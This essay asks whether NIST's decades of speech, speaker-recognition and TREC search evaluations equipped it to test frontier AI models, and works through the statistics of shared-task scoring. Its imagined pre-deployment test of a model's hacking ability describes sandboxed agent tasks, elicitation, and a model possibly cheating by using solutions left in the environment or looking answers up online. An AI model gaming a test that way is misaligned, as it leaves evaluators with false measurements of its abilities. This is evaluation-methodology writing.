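# Could NIST have built frontier AI testing from its own measurement programs?

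## What NIST does, and what testing a frontier model requires

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is the US government's measurement laboratory and part of the Department of Commerce. Congress founded it in 1901 as the National Bureau of Standards because, according to NIST (2009), American industry had poorer measurements than its British and German rivals. It took its present name in 1988. NIST does not regulate industries or force anyone to follow its standards, according to IEEE's reference entry *NIST*. A company that does badly on a NIST test may lose customers, but NIST cannot fine the company or take its product off the market.

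In 2023 the government asked NIST to help test frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day. The NIST body that does this work ("the institute" from here on) opened in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (NIST, 2025). By November 2026 its web page had the current name, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The last change follows President Trump's September 2026 order that federal agencies replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", or SI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), a term NIST now also applies to the fingerprint matchers of the 1960s.

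People from AI companies, AI safety organizations and universities came to lead much of the institute's work. NIST already employed people who had spent decades testing speech recognizers, search engines, translation programs and face recognition systems. How far they could have got without the outside recruits depends on what they knew how to do in 2023 and what it takes to test a frontier model.

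### The laboratory behind the AI tests

Nearly all of NIST's AI testing before 2023 took place in its Information Technology Laboratory (ITL), one of six research laboratories. The National Academies' *Overview of the Information Technology Laboratory* (2025) counts 689 ITL staff in 2024, of whom 393 were federal employees and most of the rest were contractors and guest researchers. ITL's budget was about $180 million a year, part of it from other agencies (sponsors) that pay ITL to do work for them.

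ITL has six divisions, and three are relevant to frontier testing. The Information Access Division, now the Technology Test and Evaluation Division, has tested language, search and biometric systems for decades. The Statistical Engineering Division studies how to design experiments and state the uncertainty of a measurement. The Computer Security Division writes security standards for federal systems and maintains the National Vulnerability Database, a public catalog of software flaws. So in 2023 NIST had AI testers, statisticians and security specialists in one laboratory, though in separate divisions.

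NIST dates its AI testing from the late 1960s, when it began measuring automated fingerprint identification. NIST's *SI measurement and evaluation* reports hundreds of evaluations of thousands of systems since then. Most measured accuracy and robustness, meaning whether accuracy holds up on noisy or unfamiliar data. *Artificial Intelligence Measurement and Evaluation* (2021), a draft NIST staff wrote for a workshop, names a few exceptions, such as a study of bias in face recognition. It also lists safety among the properties the staff wanted to measure, but they had not settled on a way to do it. They wrote that "safety" had many different meanings and that they were considering formal methods as well as methods from fields like healthcare and insurance.

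### How a shared-task evaluation works

The typical NIST test is a shared-task evaluation, in which many teams run their systems on the same data and NIST scores them all by the same metric. Przybocki (2020), then chief of the testing division, drew this process in *Challenge Initiatives* as a loop of planning, data, evaluation and a workshop, with a research community at the center.

To plan a test of systems that search recordings for a spoken word, for example, NIST writes a specification that fixes the task and the metric. Following written guidelines, listeners then mark every place in the recordings where the word occurs. Their marks become the ground truth, the answers that everyone accepts as correct. Teams receive some of the marked recordings to develop their systems on, and NIST holds back the rest for the evaluation. In the evaluation, the teams run their systems on recordings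 without marks and submit the output.

A system can find every occurrence of a word by reporting it everywhere, so the metric must account for false alarms. One way to do this is to fix the rate of false alarms and compare the misses. If the word occurs 200 times and a system finds 170 of them at the permitted rate, its miss rate is 15%, which NIST can compare with every other team's. At the workshop, the teams explain how they built their systems and where the systems went wrong, and the discussion informs the plan for the next round.

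NIST keeps test data hidden to varying degrees. In what Przybocki calls the honor system, NIST sends out unmarked data and trusts the teams to use them properly, which is quick and works for hundreds of systems. In the stricter method, teams deliver complete, working systems that NIST runs itself, so the data stay at NIST and can be used again. Test data kept secret in this way are called sequestered data. In July 2026, NIST began a program of this kind for large vision-language models, with tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety video. As PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* explains, secrecy is meant to keep test questions out of training data, where they would inflate the scores. Secrecy probably does not solve every problem with the scores. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) simulated a market of AI developers and found that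 private test sets brought scores closer to users' satisfaction on most benchmarks but moved them further away on a few. The simulation is stylized, and they offer it as a source of hypotheses.

In most shared tasks, people can settle the right answers before any system runs. The teams also want to win, so they work to get the best out of their own systems. Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities can't rely on either of these conditions.

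### An imagined test of a model's hacking ability

Suppose a developer will release a new model in six weeks, and a government body wants to know whether the model could break into a company's network without human help. Finding out requires a dangerous-capability evaluation, a test of whether a model can do or assist something seriously harmful. Because it happens before release, it is also pre-deployment testing. The steps below largely follow the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), a guide by government testing bodies from nine countries and the European Union. The guide mainly covers automatically scored questions, but the network expects many of the practices to carry over to agents, models that use tools and take many steps toward a goal on their own. The guide builds on a draft that the institute opened for comment in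 January 2026 with NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The institute says the draft reflects its experience testing models with leading AI companies, as well as measurement research at NIST and elsewhere.

Testers first need access to the model, and they have to agree with the developer on which version they get and whether its safeguards, which make it refuse harmful requests, are on. With the safeguards on, a failure may only mean that the model refused. The institute cannot demand any of this, because it works through what NIST describes as voluntary agreements with developers. Someone also has to supply the computing power for thousands of long runs.

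Next the testers must decide what "hacking ability" means. NIST staff at the institute have complained that many AI evaluations lack a precise definition of what they measured. A workable definition might be the ability to find a flaw in an ordinary business server and use it to get in, starting without a password. Finding flaws and exploiting them are different skills, so the testers would score them separately.

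Testers then need tasks, say 100 small simulated networks, each with a secret file for the model to retrieve. Public hacking benchmarks are convenient, but the model may have seen the answers in training, or the best models may all score too high to be told apart. Writing new tasks requires people who know how real break-ins happen.

The first runs will probably go badly because the model misreads the instructions, misuses a tool, or reaches its text limit partway through. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training or more computing time. Here, engineers try different instructions, let the model reason for longer, and build software that lets it type commands and keep notes. Each change can affect the score, so the International Network wants engineers to split the tasks into three sets. With 100 tasks, they might experiment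 freely on 3, tune on 72, and keep 25 untouched for the final run. The Network considers tuning on the final tasks among the most common and most damaging mistakes in this work. All the runs take place in a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the agent cannot affect other systems.

To score an attempt, a program can check whether the model got the file, but staff also have to read the records of what the model did, because it may have found a solution left in the test environment or looked up the answer online. Partial progress and written plans of attack have no single correct answer, so testers who want to grade them need a rubric written with experts, and usually a second AI model to apply it. They check that model's grades against human judgments on a sample. Testers must also choose whether to measure success per attempt or over several attempts. A model that succeeds in 20%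 of attempts at a task will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time. Which rate matters depends on whether an attacker gets a single chance or can retry unnoticed.

If the model solves 15 of the 25 final tasks, it scores 60%. To judge whether that is high, the testers pay security professionals to attempt the same tasks under the same conditions. The 60% is also a rough estimate. If the 25 tasks are a random sample of similar tasks, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 25), or about 0.098, and the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 41% to 79%. An older model that solved 12 tasks might be just as good. With 100 final tasks, the interval would shrink to about 50% to 70%, but the experts would have to build 75 more networks.

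The words "of similar tasks" matter in that calculation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a NIST publication, distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, the two can differ and call for different calculations. For a hacking test, the wider figure is the one that matters, because no attacker will face those 25 networks.

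After a model is scored, its risk still has to be judged, because a high-scoring model adds little danger if criminals can already do the same with free tools. A more direct test is an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who do not, much as a drug trial compares patients. Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 practitioners of such studies for *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation* (2026) and found methodological problems at every stage, with solutions only now emerging. On November 24, 2026, the institute published its own draft guidance on uplift studies, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift*. Once the measurements are done, someone still has to decide how much danger is too much, and by then the six weeks are nearly over.

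### Eight requirements

A body that means to run such tests regularly, and not only for hacking, needs eight things.

1. Statistical test design. Its staff must be able to work out how many tasks and repeated runs a test needs, and how far the result reaches beyond those tasks.
2. Sequestered data and neutrality. It must keep its tasks secret, and have no stake in who does well. Dave and colleagues point out that evaluators may face a conflict of interest when the developers they evaluate also pay them.
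3. Scoring of open-ended output. It must turn essays, plans and half-finished attacks into grades that independent graders would reproduce.
4. Elicitation and agent engineering. Without these a low score says little, because the fault may lie with the testers.
5. Subject expertise in biology and cybersecurity. Someone has to know which step of a break-in is hard, or which laboratory step defeats a beginner.
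6. Access to models and computing power, ideally before release and with safeguards off.
7. A mandate, with a theory of which harms matter. The institute's current one, as NIST states it, is to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A different theory, with discrimination or fraud at its center, would lead to quite different tests.
8. Speed, with the money and the competitive pay that it takes. By April 2026 NIST (2026) had put the country's capacity to evaluate AI systems rapidly among its strategic priorities. A shared task that runs once a year can wait for its workshop, but a release date is the developer's to set.

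The first five depend mostly on skill, except for neutrality, which depends as much on an agency's position and reputation. The last three depend largely on Congress, the White House and the developers, regardless of who works at NIST.

### Three versions of the question

"Could NIST have done this without the outside recruits?" is really three questions, and the same evidence can support different answers to them.

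In the narrowest version of the question, NIST gets the same money and mandate as the institute did but hires nobody. It reassigns people from ITL and its other laboratories and lets them learn on the job. This version assumes access, mandate and budget, so the answer depends on whether the existing staff had the skills in the first five requirements or could have acquired them in time.

The second version lets NIST hire from universities, contractors and other agencies, but not from AI companies or AI safety organizations. This would not have been unusual for ITL, which had 159 contractors and 89 guest researchers in 2024, according to the National Academies. The restriction is also milder than it sounds, since some of the institute's actual recruits came from universities and could still have been hired. The answer depends mainly on how many people outside AI companies and safety organizations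 knew how to do elicitation and build agents in 2023 and 2024.

Under the third version, NIST would eventually have reached the same capacity, and the question is how much later. A year's delay may matter little for a fingerprint standard, but if pre-deployment testing is a year late, every model released during that year goes out without the test. Results that arrive after release can still help people who buy the model or defend against it, but they come too late to inform the developer's decision to release it.

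## Speech and speaker recognition tests since 1987

In 1969 John R. Pierce of Bell Labs published a letter dismissing speech recognition research as a waste of money. He thought a general-purpose recognizer would need a native speaker's intelligence and knowledge of the language, because people guess much of what they think they hear. According to Furui's summary of the letter in *Whither Speech Recognition?* (2015), Pierce also held that researchers had gained no solid knowledge and that their experiments were merely experiences. Bell Labs stopped its speech recognition research for several years.

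Scored competitions gave funders an answer to the complaint about method. When every team tests on its own recordings, an outsider cannot tell whether a better score means a better system. In 1986 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research-funding agency, began planning common tests for the groups it funded, and NIST (then still the National Bureau of Standards) took on choosing the recordings and standardizing the scoring. Program managers could then check whether a system made fewer mistakes on new sentences than it had the year before, without having to judge the theory of speech behind it. This let DARPA fund progress without settling whether Pierce was right about native-speaker intelligence.

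### The first DARPA tests

The first round, in March 1987, did not give every group the same test. According to Pallett's *Selected Test Material, Test and Scoring Procedures*, the research company BBN reported results on 100 sentences from four speakers, and a month later Carnegie Mellon University reported results on 100 sentences from ten others. Each group also ran its system on 90 sentences from three visitors who spoke into a microphone on site. These live sessions took a lot of effort, and NIST had dropped them by June 1988. By then every system was tested on the same 300 sentences from 12 speakers, who read aloud queries about naval ships from a vocabulary of 991 words.

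Pallett, who worked at NIST, openly acknowledged the mistakes. He had described the test sentences as randomly chosen, but NIST had typically taken the first 25 on each speaker's tape, and people tend to read more carefully at the start of a session. For October 1987, NIST deliberately reused 40 sentences that BBN's system had got wrong in March, which skewed the totals. In 1988, researchers noticed that 8 of the 12 test speakers also appeared in a data set that teams might train on, so they agreed on a standard training set of 72 other speakers. This overlap was a small, early case of the contamination that now affects tests of language models. NIST also held back some recordings for later rounds.

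### Counting word errors

The standard score in these tests is the word error rate. A program lines up the recognizer's output with the reference transcript and counts substitutions (S), deletions (D) and insertions (I), then divides by the number of words in the reference (N):

WER = (S + D + I) / N

If a speaker says "show all ships in the gulf before Monday" and the recognizer outputs "show ships in the golf before on Monday", it has deleted "all", substituted "golf" for "gulf" and inserted "on". Dividing these three errors by the eight words in the reference gives an error rate of 37.5%. The recognizer got 75% of the reference words right, but that figure doesn't count the insertion.

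The error rate counts insertions, so it can exceed 100%. Some October 1987 results without a grammar (rules about which words may follow which) had roughly 78% substitutions, 75% insertions and 1.5% deletions, for an error rate of about 155%. With a grammar, the best systems had error rates of about 6.5%.

Scoring a speech recognition system against a transcript requires deciding what counts as the same word. BBN's system wrote "San Diego" as two words where the standard lexicon had one, and Carnegie Mellon's sometimes attached a number to a word to mark a pronunciation. BBN, Carnegie Mellon, Texas Instruments and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory gave NIST their scoring software, and NIST wrote a program that combined the features it liked best. NIST's scoring used a standard spelling for every word, so "is not" in place of "isn't" counted as two errors.

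Alignment can give misleading error rates, because a program looking for the best match will find some matches by chance. Pallett reported a simulation of this by a researcher named Hunt. A very poor recognizer had true deletion and insertion rates of 26.9% and 100%, but the alignment program measured them as 0.16% and 73.2%. For a good recognizer, both rates were off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The method was therefore safe for comparing the leading systems but not for describing the worst ones, as NIST told its users.

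### Was the difference real?

If one system has a word error rate of 10.0% and another 10.6%, the difference may be due to chance. Treating each word as an independent trial would overstate the certainty of the result, because errors cluster, and one mumbled phrase can cause four of them.

From about 1990 NIST's scoring tools therefore included a matched-pairs test for comparing two systems, which Larry Gillick and Stephen Cox had described in 1989. The software cuts the recordings into segments, separated by stretches that both systems transcribed correctly, so that errors in one segment should have little to do with errors in the next. It subtracts one system's error count from the other's in each segment, then divides the average difference by its standard error. If there are 400 segments, with an average difference of 0.1 errors and a standard deviation of 1.2, the standard error is 1.2/√400,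 or 0.06. The ratio is then 1.67, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. With 900 segments and the same average and standard deviation, the standard error falls to 0.04 and the ratio rises to 2.5, so NIST would call the difference significant.

Pairing helps because both systems process the same hard passages, so subtracting one system's score from the other's removes much of the effect of that shared difficulty. The same approach works when two language models attempt the same hacking tasks. But a statistically significant difference across 900 segments from 12 speakers does not show that the ranking would hold for 12 other speakers, and comparisons of language models have the same limit.

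### Misses, false alarms and what they cost

In 1996 NIST began a separate series of tests on recognizing who is speaking. In each trial, a system gets a recording of a known person and a second recording, and must determine whether that person is speaking in the second one. It can miss the person or raise a false alarm. The system scores each trial and accepts a match if the score is above a threshold, so a team can trade one kind of error for the other by moving the threshold.

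NIST's main tool for showing this trade is the detection error tradeoff (DET) curve, which Martin, Doddington and colleagues introduced in *The DET Curve in Assessment of Detection Task Performance*. It plots the miss rate against the false alarm rate at every possible threshold. Both axes are stretched according to the normal distribution, which spreads out the good systems that an ordinary plot squeezes into one corner. The curves are nearly straight lines if the scores are normally distributed.

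A curve does not name a winner, though. For that NIST uses a detection cost function:

Cost = C(miss) × P(target) × miss rate + C(false alarm) × (1 − P(target)) × false alarm rate

The two C terms are the weights given to each kind of error, and P(target) is the assumed share of trials in which the known person is speaking. Suppose the known person is speaking in 100 of 10,000 trials. System A misses 5% of those and raises false alarms in 1% of the rest. System B misses 20% but raises false alarms in 0.2%. The costs below are totals over all the trials.

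| | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss counts 10 | Cost if a miss counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 5 | 99 | 149 | 104 |
| System B | 20 | 20 | 220 | 40 |
| Always answers "no" | 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 |

System A is better than System B if a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, but worse if the two errors are equally bad. To show whether a system does better than giving the same answer every time, NIST divides its detection cost by that of the better of two trivial systems, one that always answers yes and one that always answers no. When the errors are equally bad, B scores 0.40 and A scores 1.04, which is worse than the trivial system.

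Both sets of costs come from real NIST tests. Martin and colleagues used a 10:1 weighting to mark the best operating points on one of their speaker recognition plots. In its plan for the latest round, NIST (2024) weighted the errors equally and averaged the results for two assumed target rates, 1% and 0.5%. Neither choice is right for every application. Gonzalez-Rodriguez, in *Evaluating Automatic Speaker Recognition systems*, contrasts a high-security application, where letting an impostor in is the serious error, with a low-risk service, where the provider wants to avoid annoying real users.

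Teams in the earlier rounds also had to set their thresholds before they saw the answers. NIST could then compare a team's actual detection cost with the lowest its scores would have allowed. A large gap meant that the system separated voices well but was poorly calibrated, because its builders had chosen the wrong threshold.

All of this is useful for frontier testing, because a body that declares a model safe or dangerous can also miss a danger or raise a false alarm. NIST's staff knew how to make the tradeoff between those errors explicit. They had much less practice at deciding how much weight to give a failure to detect that a model can help with a biological weapon.

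### Harder tasks, higher error rates

Error rates in NIST's speech recognition tests did not fall steadily after 1987, because the tasks kept getting harder. NIST moved from read queries to radio and television news. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) gives the lowest error rate on news as 16.2% in 1997 and 13.5% in 1998. The best 1998 system among those required to finish within ten times the length of the recording reached 16.1%, about the same as the best overall result a year earlier.

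Ordinary conversation was much harder. Error rates in NIST tests were still 25–30% for telephone conversations, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, and even higher for meetings recorded from a few feet away. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* describes a series of tests whose last rounds, from 2005 to 2009, focused on meetings. Comparing the 6.5% error rate in 1987 with the 25% rate some fifteen years later shows almost nothing about progress, because the tests used different kinds of speech.

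Speaker recognition is also sensitive to test conditions. Researchers often report the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the miss rate equals the false alarm rate. Gonzalez-Rodriguez gives examples from the mid-2000s in which this rate rose from 2% on telephone speech to between 4% and 8% when the test recording came from another microphone, and from 3% to 8% when the speaker changed language between recordings. A single accuracy figure would have hidden these differences, so NIST reported results by condition.

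The first round of the speaker series had 10 systems and 4,000 trials. In *A Brief History of the NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluations*, Greenberg (2024) counts about 20 evaluations since then, the recent ones typically with hundreds of systems and millions of trials. In the 2024 round, 11 teams from 26 sites tried to detect people from audio, video or both, as Greenberg, Diduch and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2024 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation*. Combining audio and video improved results significantly, as did unrestricted training data. Single models performed competitively with combinations of several, which had long been the usual way to win. The latest publication, Singer, Greenberg and colleagues' *Analysis of the NIST 2024 Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (2026), examines the audio results more closely and briefly discusses where the series might go next.

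The speech transcription tests have fared worse. In 2008 NIST's *Benchmark Tests* listed ten current series in speech, language and video. By August 2026 NIST's *Past Projects* included Rich Transcription, the keyword search series and OpenSAT, a speech analytics series that ended in 2020. Some of these tests had depended on programs whose sponsors could turn to other work.

### Did the tests cause the progress?

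According to NIST's *Speaker Recognition*, the overarching aim of the tests was always "to drive the technology forward" as well as to measure it. The best evidence on whether they did so comes from a group at Brno University of Technology that had competed since 2006. For *13 years of speaker recognition research at BUT*, Matějka, Plchot and colleagues (2020) ran five generations of methods on NIST test sets from 2004 to 2018, training each method only on data available by the year of the test.

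Newer methods generally performed better. A neural network method from the late 2010s, trained only on data that existed in 2006, beat the group's main entry from that year, which combined 11 systems. More data therefore cannot fully explain the improvement. The group then trained every method on an unrelated collection of recordings and found that error rates mostly rose from one NIST test to the next. The tests had become harder, so the official scores understate how much the technology improved.

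This shows that there was real progress, but not that NIST caused it. Some details in the Brno history do suggest that NIST's evaluations contributed. One technique, which corrects for differences between telephones and recording lines, performed very well in the 2004 evaluation but went largely unnoticed because it was not part of a top system. Two years later it did very well in a much more prominent entry and became the standard approach, so the evaluations helped spread it, although it took two rounds. NIST's old test sets also became training data for later systems, and the newest method needed a lot of it. When NIST moved to non-English calls recorded abroad in 2016, teams had to work on adapting their systems to unfamiliar speech.

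NIST also contributed a method called ROVER, which its engineer Jonathan Fiscus developed. It aligns the transcripts of several speech recognizers and chooses each word by vote. Baker, Deng and colleagues (2009) cite it in their review of developments in speech recognition.

Most of the modeling ideas, however, came from research groups, and one of the most important was developed at a 2008 summer workshop at Johns Hopkins University. NIST was also not the only body able to organize a competition, since the research institute SRI ran one in 2016. Some of the best scores from 2010 came partly from over-tuning to the test, according to Matějka and colleagues, who took part in the evaluations and open their paper by thanking NIST. No one can know what would have happened without the evaluations, but they probably sped up progress and steered it toward problems the sponsors cared about, while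 most of the inventions would probably have come anyway.

### What NIST's speech testers could bring to generative models

Task design carries over most directly to frontier AI testing. Pallett's group learned from its own mistakes to sample test items randomly, keep test speakers out of the training data and write down every scoring convention. The matched-pairs test and the cost function need little change. In 2023, a tester from this program would have known to ask how many tasks a hacking benchmark had and which kind of error it was meant to avoid.

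NIST's speech and speaker tests also gave it the logistical experience to run a large evaluation of language models. *Information Technology Measurement and Testing Activities at NIST* reports that the first speech collections went out on magnetic tapes that were often unreadable, and that NIST then tried videotape and digital audio tape before settling on CD-ROM. In the test of telephone speech that NIST (2000) documented, BBN and AT&T both found bugs after submitting. NIST kept BBN's faulty run under a new label, added the corrected runs and recomputed the results that depended on them. NIST counted 1,347 submissions from 67 organizations in a 2019 speaker recognition challenge.

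Even in its home field, NIST worked at the center of a group of outside specialists. Doddington, a co-author of the DET paper, was at SRI and the Defense Department, and two other co-authors were from the Defense Department. MIT's Lincoln Laboratory supplied the original alignment code, and decades later *The 2021 NIST Speaker Recognition Evaluation* (Sadjadi, Greenberg and colleagues, 2022) had a co-author from the laboratory. The Linguistic Data Consortium, a university-based organization, collected the recordings for 2024. This history counts against the idea that NIST could have built frontier AI testing without hiring anyone, and in favor of the idea that it could have done so by recruiting from universities, contractors and other agencies.

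The speech program gave NIST staff almost no practice at elicitation, which means getting the best performance out of a system. In 2024, as in most earlier rounds, teams ran their own recognizers and NIST scored the output.

NIST's staff also had an agreed answer to grade against in the recognition tests, because each recording had a transcript or a known speaker. NIST scored translated speech too, where several outputs can be right. The speaker series came closest to testing people and machines together in 2010 and 2012, when NIST invited any mix of software, untrained listeners and experts to attempt especially difficult trials, though it still knew who was speaking in every trial.

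## TREC and the judging of search results

Search results can't be scored against a transcript. Whether a document answers a request is partly a matter of opinion, and nobody can judge every document in a collection of hundreds of thousands. NIST has dealt with both problems since 1992 in the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), its yearly shared-task evaluation of search systems. NIST scheduled the latest workshop for November 16–18, 2026.

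Cyril Cleverdon ran the earliest tests of this kind at Cranfield in England, where people judged every document against every request. That works only for small collections, and before 1991 the largest one in common use had about 12,000 documents. DARPA then asked NIST for a collection of around a million, according to NIST's *Shared data and community evaluations*. Donna Harman, the NIST researcher who built it, persuaded DARPA to share it with outside groups. The first TREC used about 750,000 documents (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010, *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*). Judging all of them against 50 requests would take 37.5 million decisions, or a year's work for about 300 people at one decision a minute.

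### From a topic to a score

NIST gets around this by starting with a topic, a written statement of what someone wants to know. In the mid-1990s a topic usually had a short title, a one-sentence description and a longer narrative explaining what would count as relevant. For instance, someone who wants to know whether wind farms kill bats might specify that articles about birds don't count.

Each team runs its system on the whole collection and sends NIST a ranked list for every topic, often 1,000 documents long. TREC calls this submission a run. NIST takes the top 100 or so documents from each run and merges them into a pool without duplicates. An assessor, usually the person who wrote the topic, reads every document in the pool and marks it relevant or not. NIST treats everything outside the pool as irrelevant, on the theory that a document is probably irrelevant if many different systems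 all rank it low.

Pooling greatly reduces the number of documents to judge. In 2005 NIST pooled the top 55 documents from each of 50 runs, or at most 2,750 documents per topic from a collection of 1,033,461. Even with pooling, judging for one TREC track (a task within the conference) usually takes six contractors two to four weeks, and NIST has to train and monitor them, according to Ian Soboroff of NIST in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024). Unlike in the speech tests, NIST has no answer key until the teams submit, because their submissions determine which documents the contractors judge.

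The classic TREC score is average precision. Precision is the share of the retrieved documents that are relevant. To get average precision, the scorer works out the precision at the rank of each relevant document, adds these figures up, and divides by R, the number of relevant documents known for the topic:

AP = (sum of the precision at each relevant document's rank) / R

Suppose the assessor found four relevant documents, and a system returned this list:

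| Rank | Relevant? | Precision at this rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 1/1 = 1.00 |
| 2 | No | |
| 3 | Yes | 2/3 = 0.67 |
| 4 | No | |
| 5 | No | |
| 6 | Yes | 3/6 = 0.50 |

The system never found the fourth document, so that document adds zero. Average precision is (1.00 + 0.67 + 0.50 + 0) / 4, or 0.54. If the same three documents had come first, second and third, the score would have been 0.75, because average precision is higher when a system puts good results at the top. NIST averages these scores over all the topics to get a system's overall score.

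Pooling could make this score wrong. Suppose the document at rank 2 was relevant, but no assessor saw it because this system did not contribute to the pool. Counting that document would make R five and the score 0.73.

### When assessors disagree

A different assessor would have marked different documents. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000), Ellen Voorhees of NIST tested how much this matters. For each topic in one TREC collection, two more assessors judged a sample of the pool, with up to 200 documents the first assessor had marked relevant and 200 the first assessor had not.

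In Voorhees's study, the assessors disagreed about most of the documents that at least one of them marked relevant. Agreement was measured by overlap, which is the number of documents that assessors agree are relevant divided by the number that any of them marked relevant. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025), which reports a repeat of the experiment, gives the overlap in the original study as 0.36.

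Voorhees then checked whether the disputes changed the ranking of the systems. Each topic had three assessors, so randomly choosing one assessor's judgments for each topic produces an answer key. For 48 topics there are 3^48 possible keys, and Voorhees sampled 100,000 of them, according to *26-Sep Voorhees* (2013), a class blog's discussion of the paper. Each key produces its own ranking of the systems. Kendall's tau compares two rankings by taking the share of system pairs they put in the same order and subtracting the share they put in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Parry and colleagues give Voorhees's figure as 0.890, which means the two rankings disagree on about 5.5% of pairs, or roughly 10 of the 190 pairs among 20 systems.

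This is probably because a strict assessor lowers every system's score, and assessors' individual quirks average out over dozens of topics. But when Soboroff and two colleagues replaced the judgments with random ones in 2001, labeling documents from the pool as relevant by chance, the best systems looked like the worst. Two other researchers later explained that random labels mostly reward a system for retrieving what other systems retrieve, while the best systems do well because they find relevant documents that the others miss.

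Parry and colleagues used a 2019 TREC collection that had queries without narratives and four grades of relevance. Eight academics made the new judgments, two per topic. Overlap fell to 0.15, but tau was 0.897, almost the same as in Voorhees's study. But some systems dropped sharply under the new judgments, and the best systems already scored about as well as a human assessor would. Researchers had been tuning systems on this collection for years, and Parry and colleagues suspect that some systems had learned the original assessors' opinions. They conclude that a test collection can reach the end of its useful life.

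### Systems outside the pool

TREC collections are meant for reuse, so a new system has to get a fair score on judgments it did not contribute to. In 1998 Justin Zobel tested this by treating each contributing run as a new system, removing from the answer key every relevant document that only that run had contributed, and scoring the run again. *Bias and the limits of pooling for large collections* (Buckley, Dimmick and colleagues, 2007) reports that the average change was 2.2% for the 1994 collection and 0.5% for the 1996 one. Switching assessors can change scores by as much, so NIST considered the collections reusable. Zobel also found that the pools missed many relevant documents, so systems were finding a smaller share of the relevant documents than their scores suggested.

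NIST later used a stricter version, which removes everything that only one team's runs had found. The change was 0.8% for the main 1999 collection, but 6.3% for the 1999 cross-language collection and 8.0% for the 2001 one. In cross-language collections, the query and the documents are in different languages.

In the 2005 collection, a run from the company Sabir Research had a mediocre score but found about 405 relevant documents that no other run had. Without them its score fell from 0.266 to 0.202, a loss of 23%. Most systems search for the words in a topic's title, but Sabir's run used 250 terms per topic taken from documents that assessors had judged relevant in an older collection. Chris Buckley, who had built the run, and three NIST researchers traced the problem to the size of the collection, which had about twice as many documents as its predecessor. NIST had also pooled the top 55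 documents from each run instead of the usual 100. So many documents contained the title words that they filled the pool and kept out relevant documents that used other vocabulary.

NIST's staff had expected this pool to be good. Zobel's test could not have revealed the problem without the Sabir run, because it compares systems with one another and misses any blind spot they all share. To measure the bias directly, TREC assessors in 2006 judged a deep random sample as well as a pool in the track with the largest collection (Sanderson and Soboroff, 2007, *Problems with Kendall's Tau*). NIST has since discouraged researchers from using a 2021 collection of its own because of pooling bias.

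### What TREC was worth

NIST hired the research institute RTI to estimate the economic return on TREC from 1991 to 2009. Rowe and colleagues at RTI estimated that every dollar NIST and its partners spent produced $3.35 to $5.07 in benefits.

A survey asked researchers what TREC had been worth to their organizations. Early interviews had shown that people could not say what they would have spent without it, so the survey used a bidding game. It showed each respondent a dollar figure and asked whether TREC had contributed at least that much. The first figure was the price of joining a data consortium plus half the cost of the organization's search researchers, multiplied by the number of years it had used TREC. For a company with ten such researchers and five years of use, the first figure would be about $4.7 million. The survey then raised the figure after each yes or lowered it after each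 no, until the respondent's answer changed.

Of the 404 people who responded, 93 were in the United States, and the estimate is based on their answers. Their organizations gained $105 million in benefits, against about $30 million in costs. Rowe and colleagues assumed that organizations that did not answer got the same benefit per dollar of research spending, which raised the total to $153 million. They then discounted costs and benefits at 7% a year. Only the higher ratio includes the organizations that did not answer.

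Both ratios are uncertain. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that the opening offer in a bidding game can pull answers toward it. They recruited respondents partly through TREC's own mailing list, which favors people who found TREC useful. They also compared TREC with a world in which no similar program existed, although they thought another agency might eventually have started one. The ratios could also be too low, because they leave out the benefits to people who merely use search engines. Respondents credited TREC with about a third of the improvement in web search between 1999 and 2009. On that basis, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching without TREC, but Rowe and colleagues considered this estimate too uncertain to include.

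The cost figures are firmer. TREC cost NIST and its partners about $29 million over 19 years, or $1.5 million a year in 2009 dollars. NIST could therefore build a field's standard test on a small budget, but it could not always keep up with industry. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research but told RTI that its influence on web search had weakened from the early 2000s, when search companies were using much larger document sets.

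### Answers with citations

Since 2024 TREC has had a track for retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system searches a collection and a language model writes an answer citing what the search found. Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues (2026) describe the second round in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*. Teams received 105 requests, each a few sentences long, and their systems had to answer each one in at most 400 words, with citations for each sentence. The organizers received more than 150 submissions.

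No single answer is correct here, so the organizers split the grading into smaller decisions. To measure completeness, they use nuggets, which are short statements of fact that a good answer should contain. For a request about sport's effects on society, one nugget was that athletes' pay is highly unequal and controversial. Language models draft the nuggets from relevant passages and label each one as vital or merely useful, and NIST's assessors edit them. The score is the share of vital nuggets that an answer fully conveys. If an answer fully conveys five of eight vital nuggets and partly conveys two others, it scores 5/8, or 62.5%.

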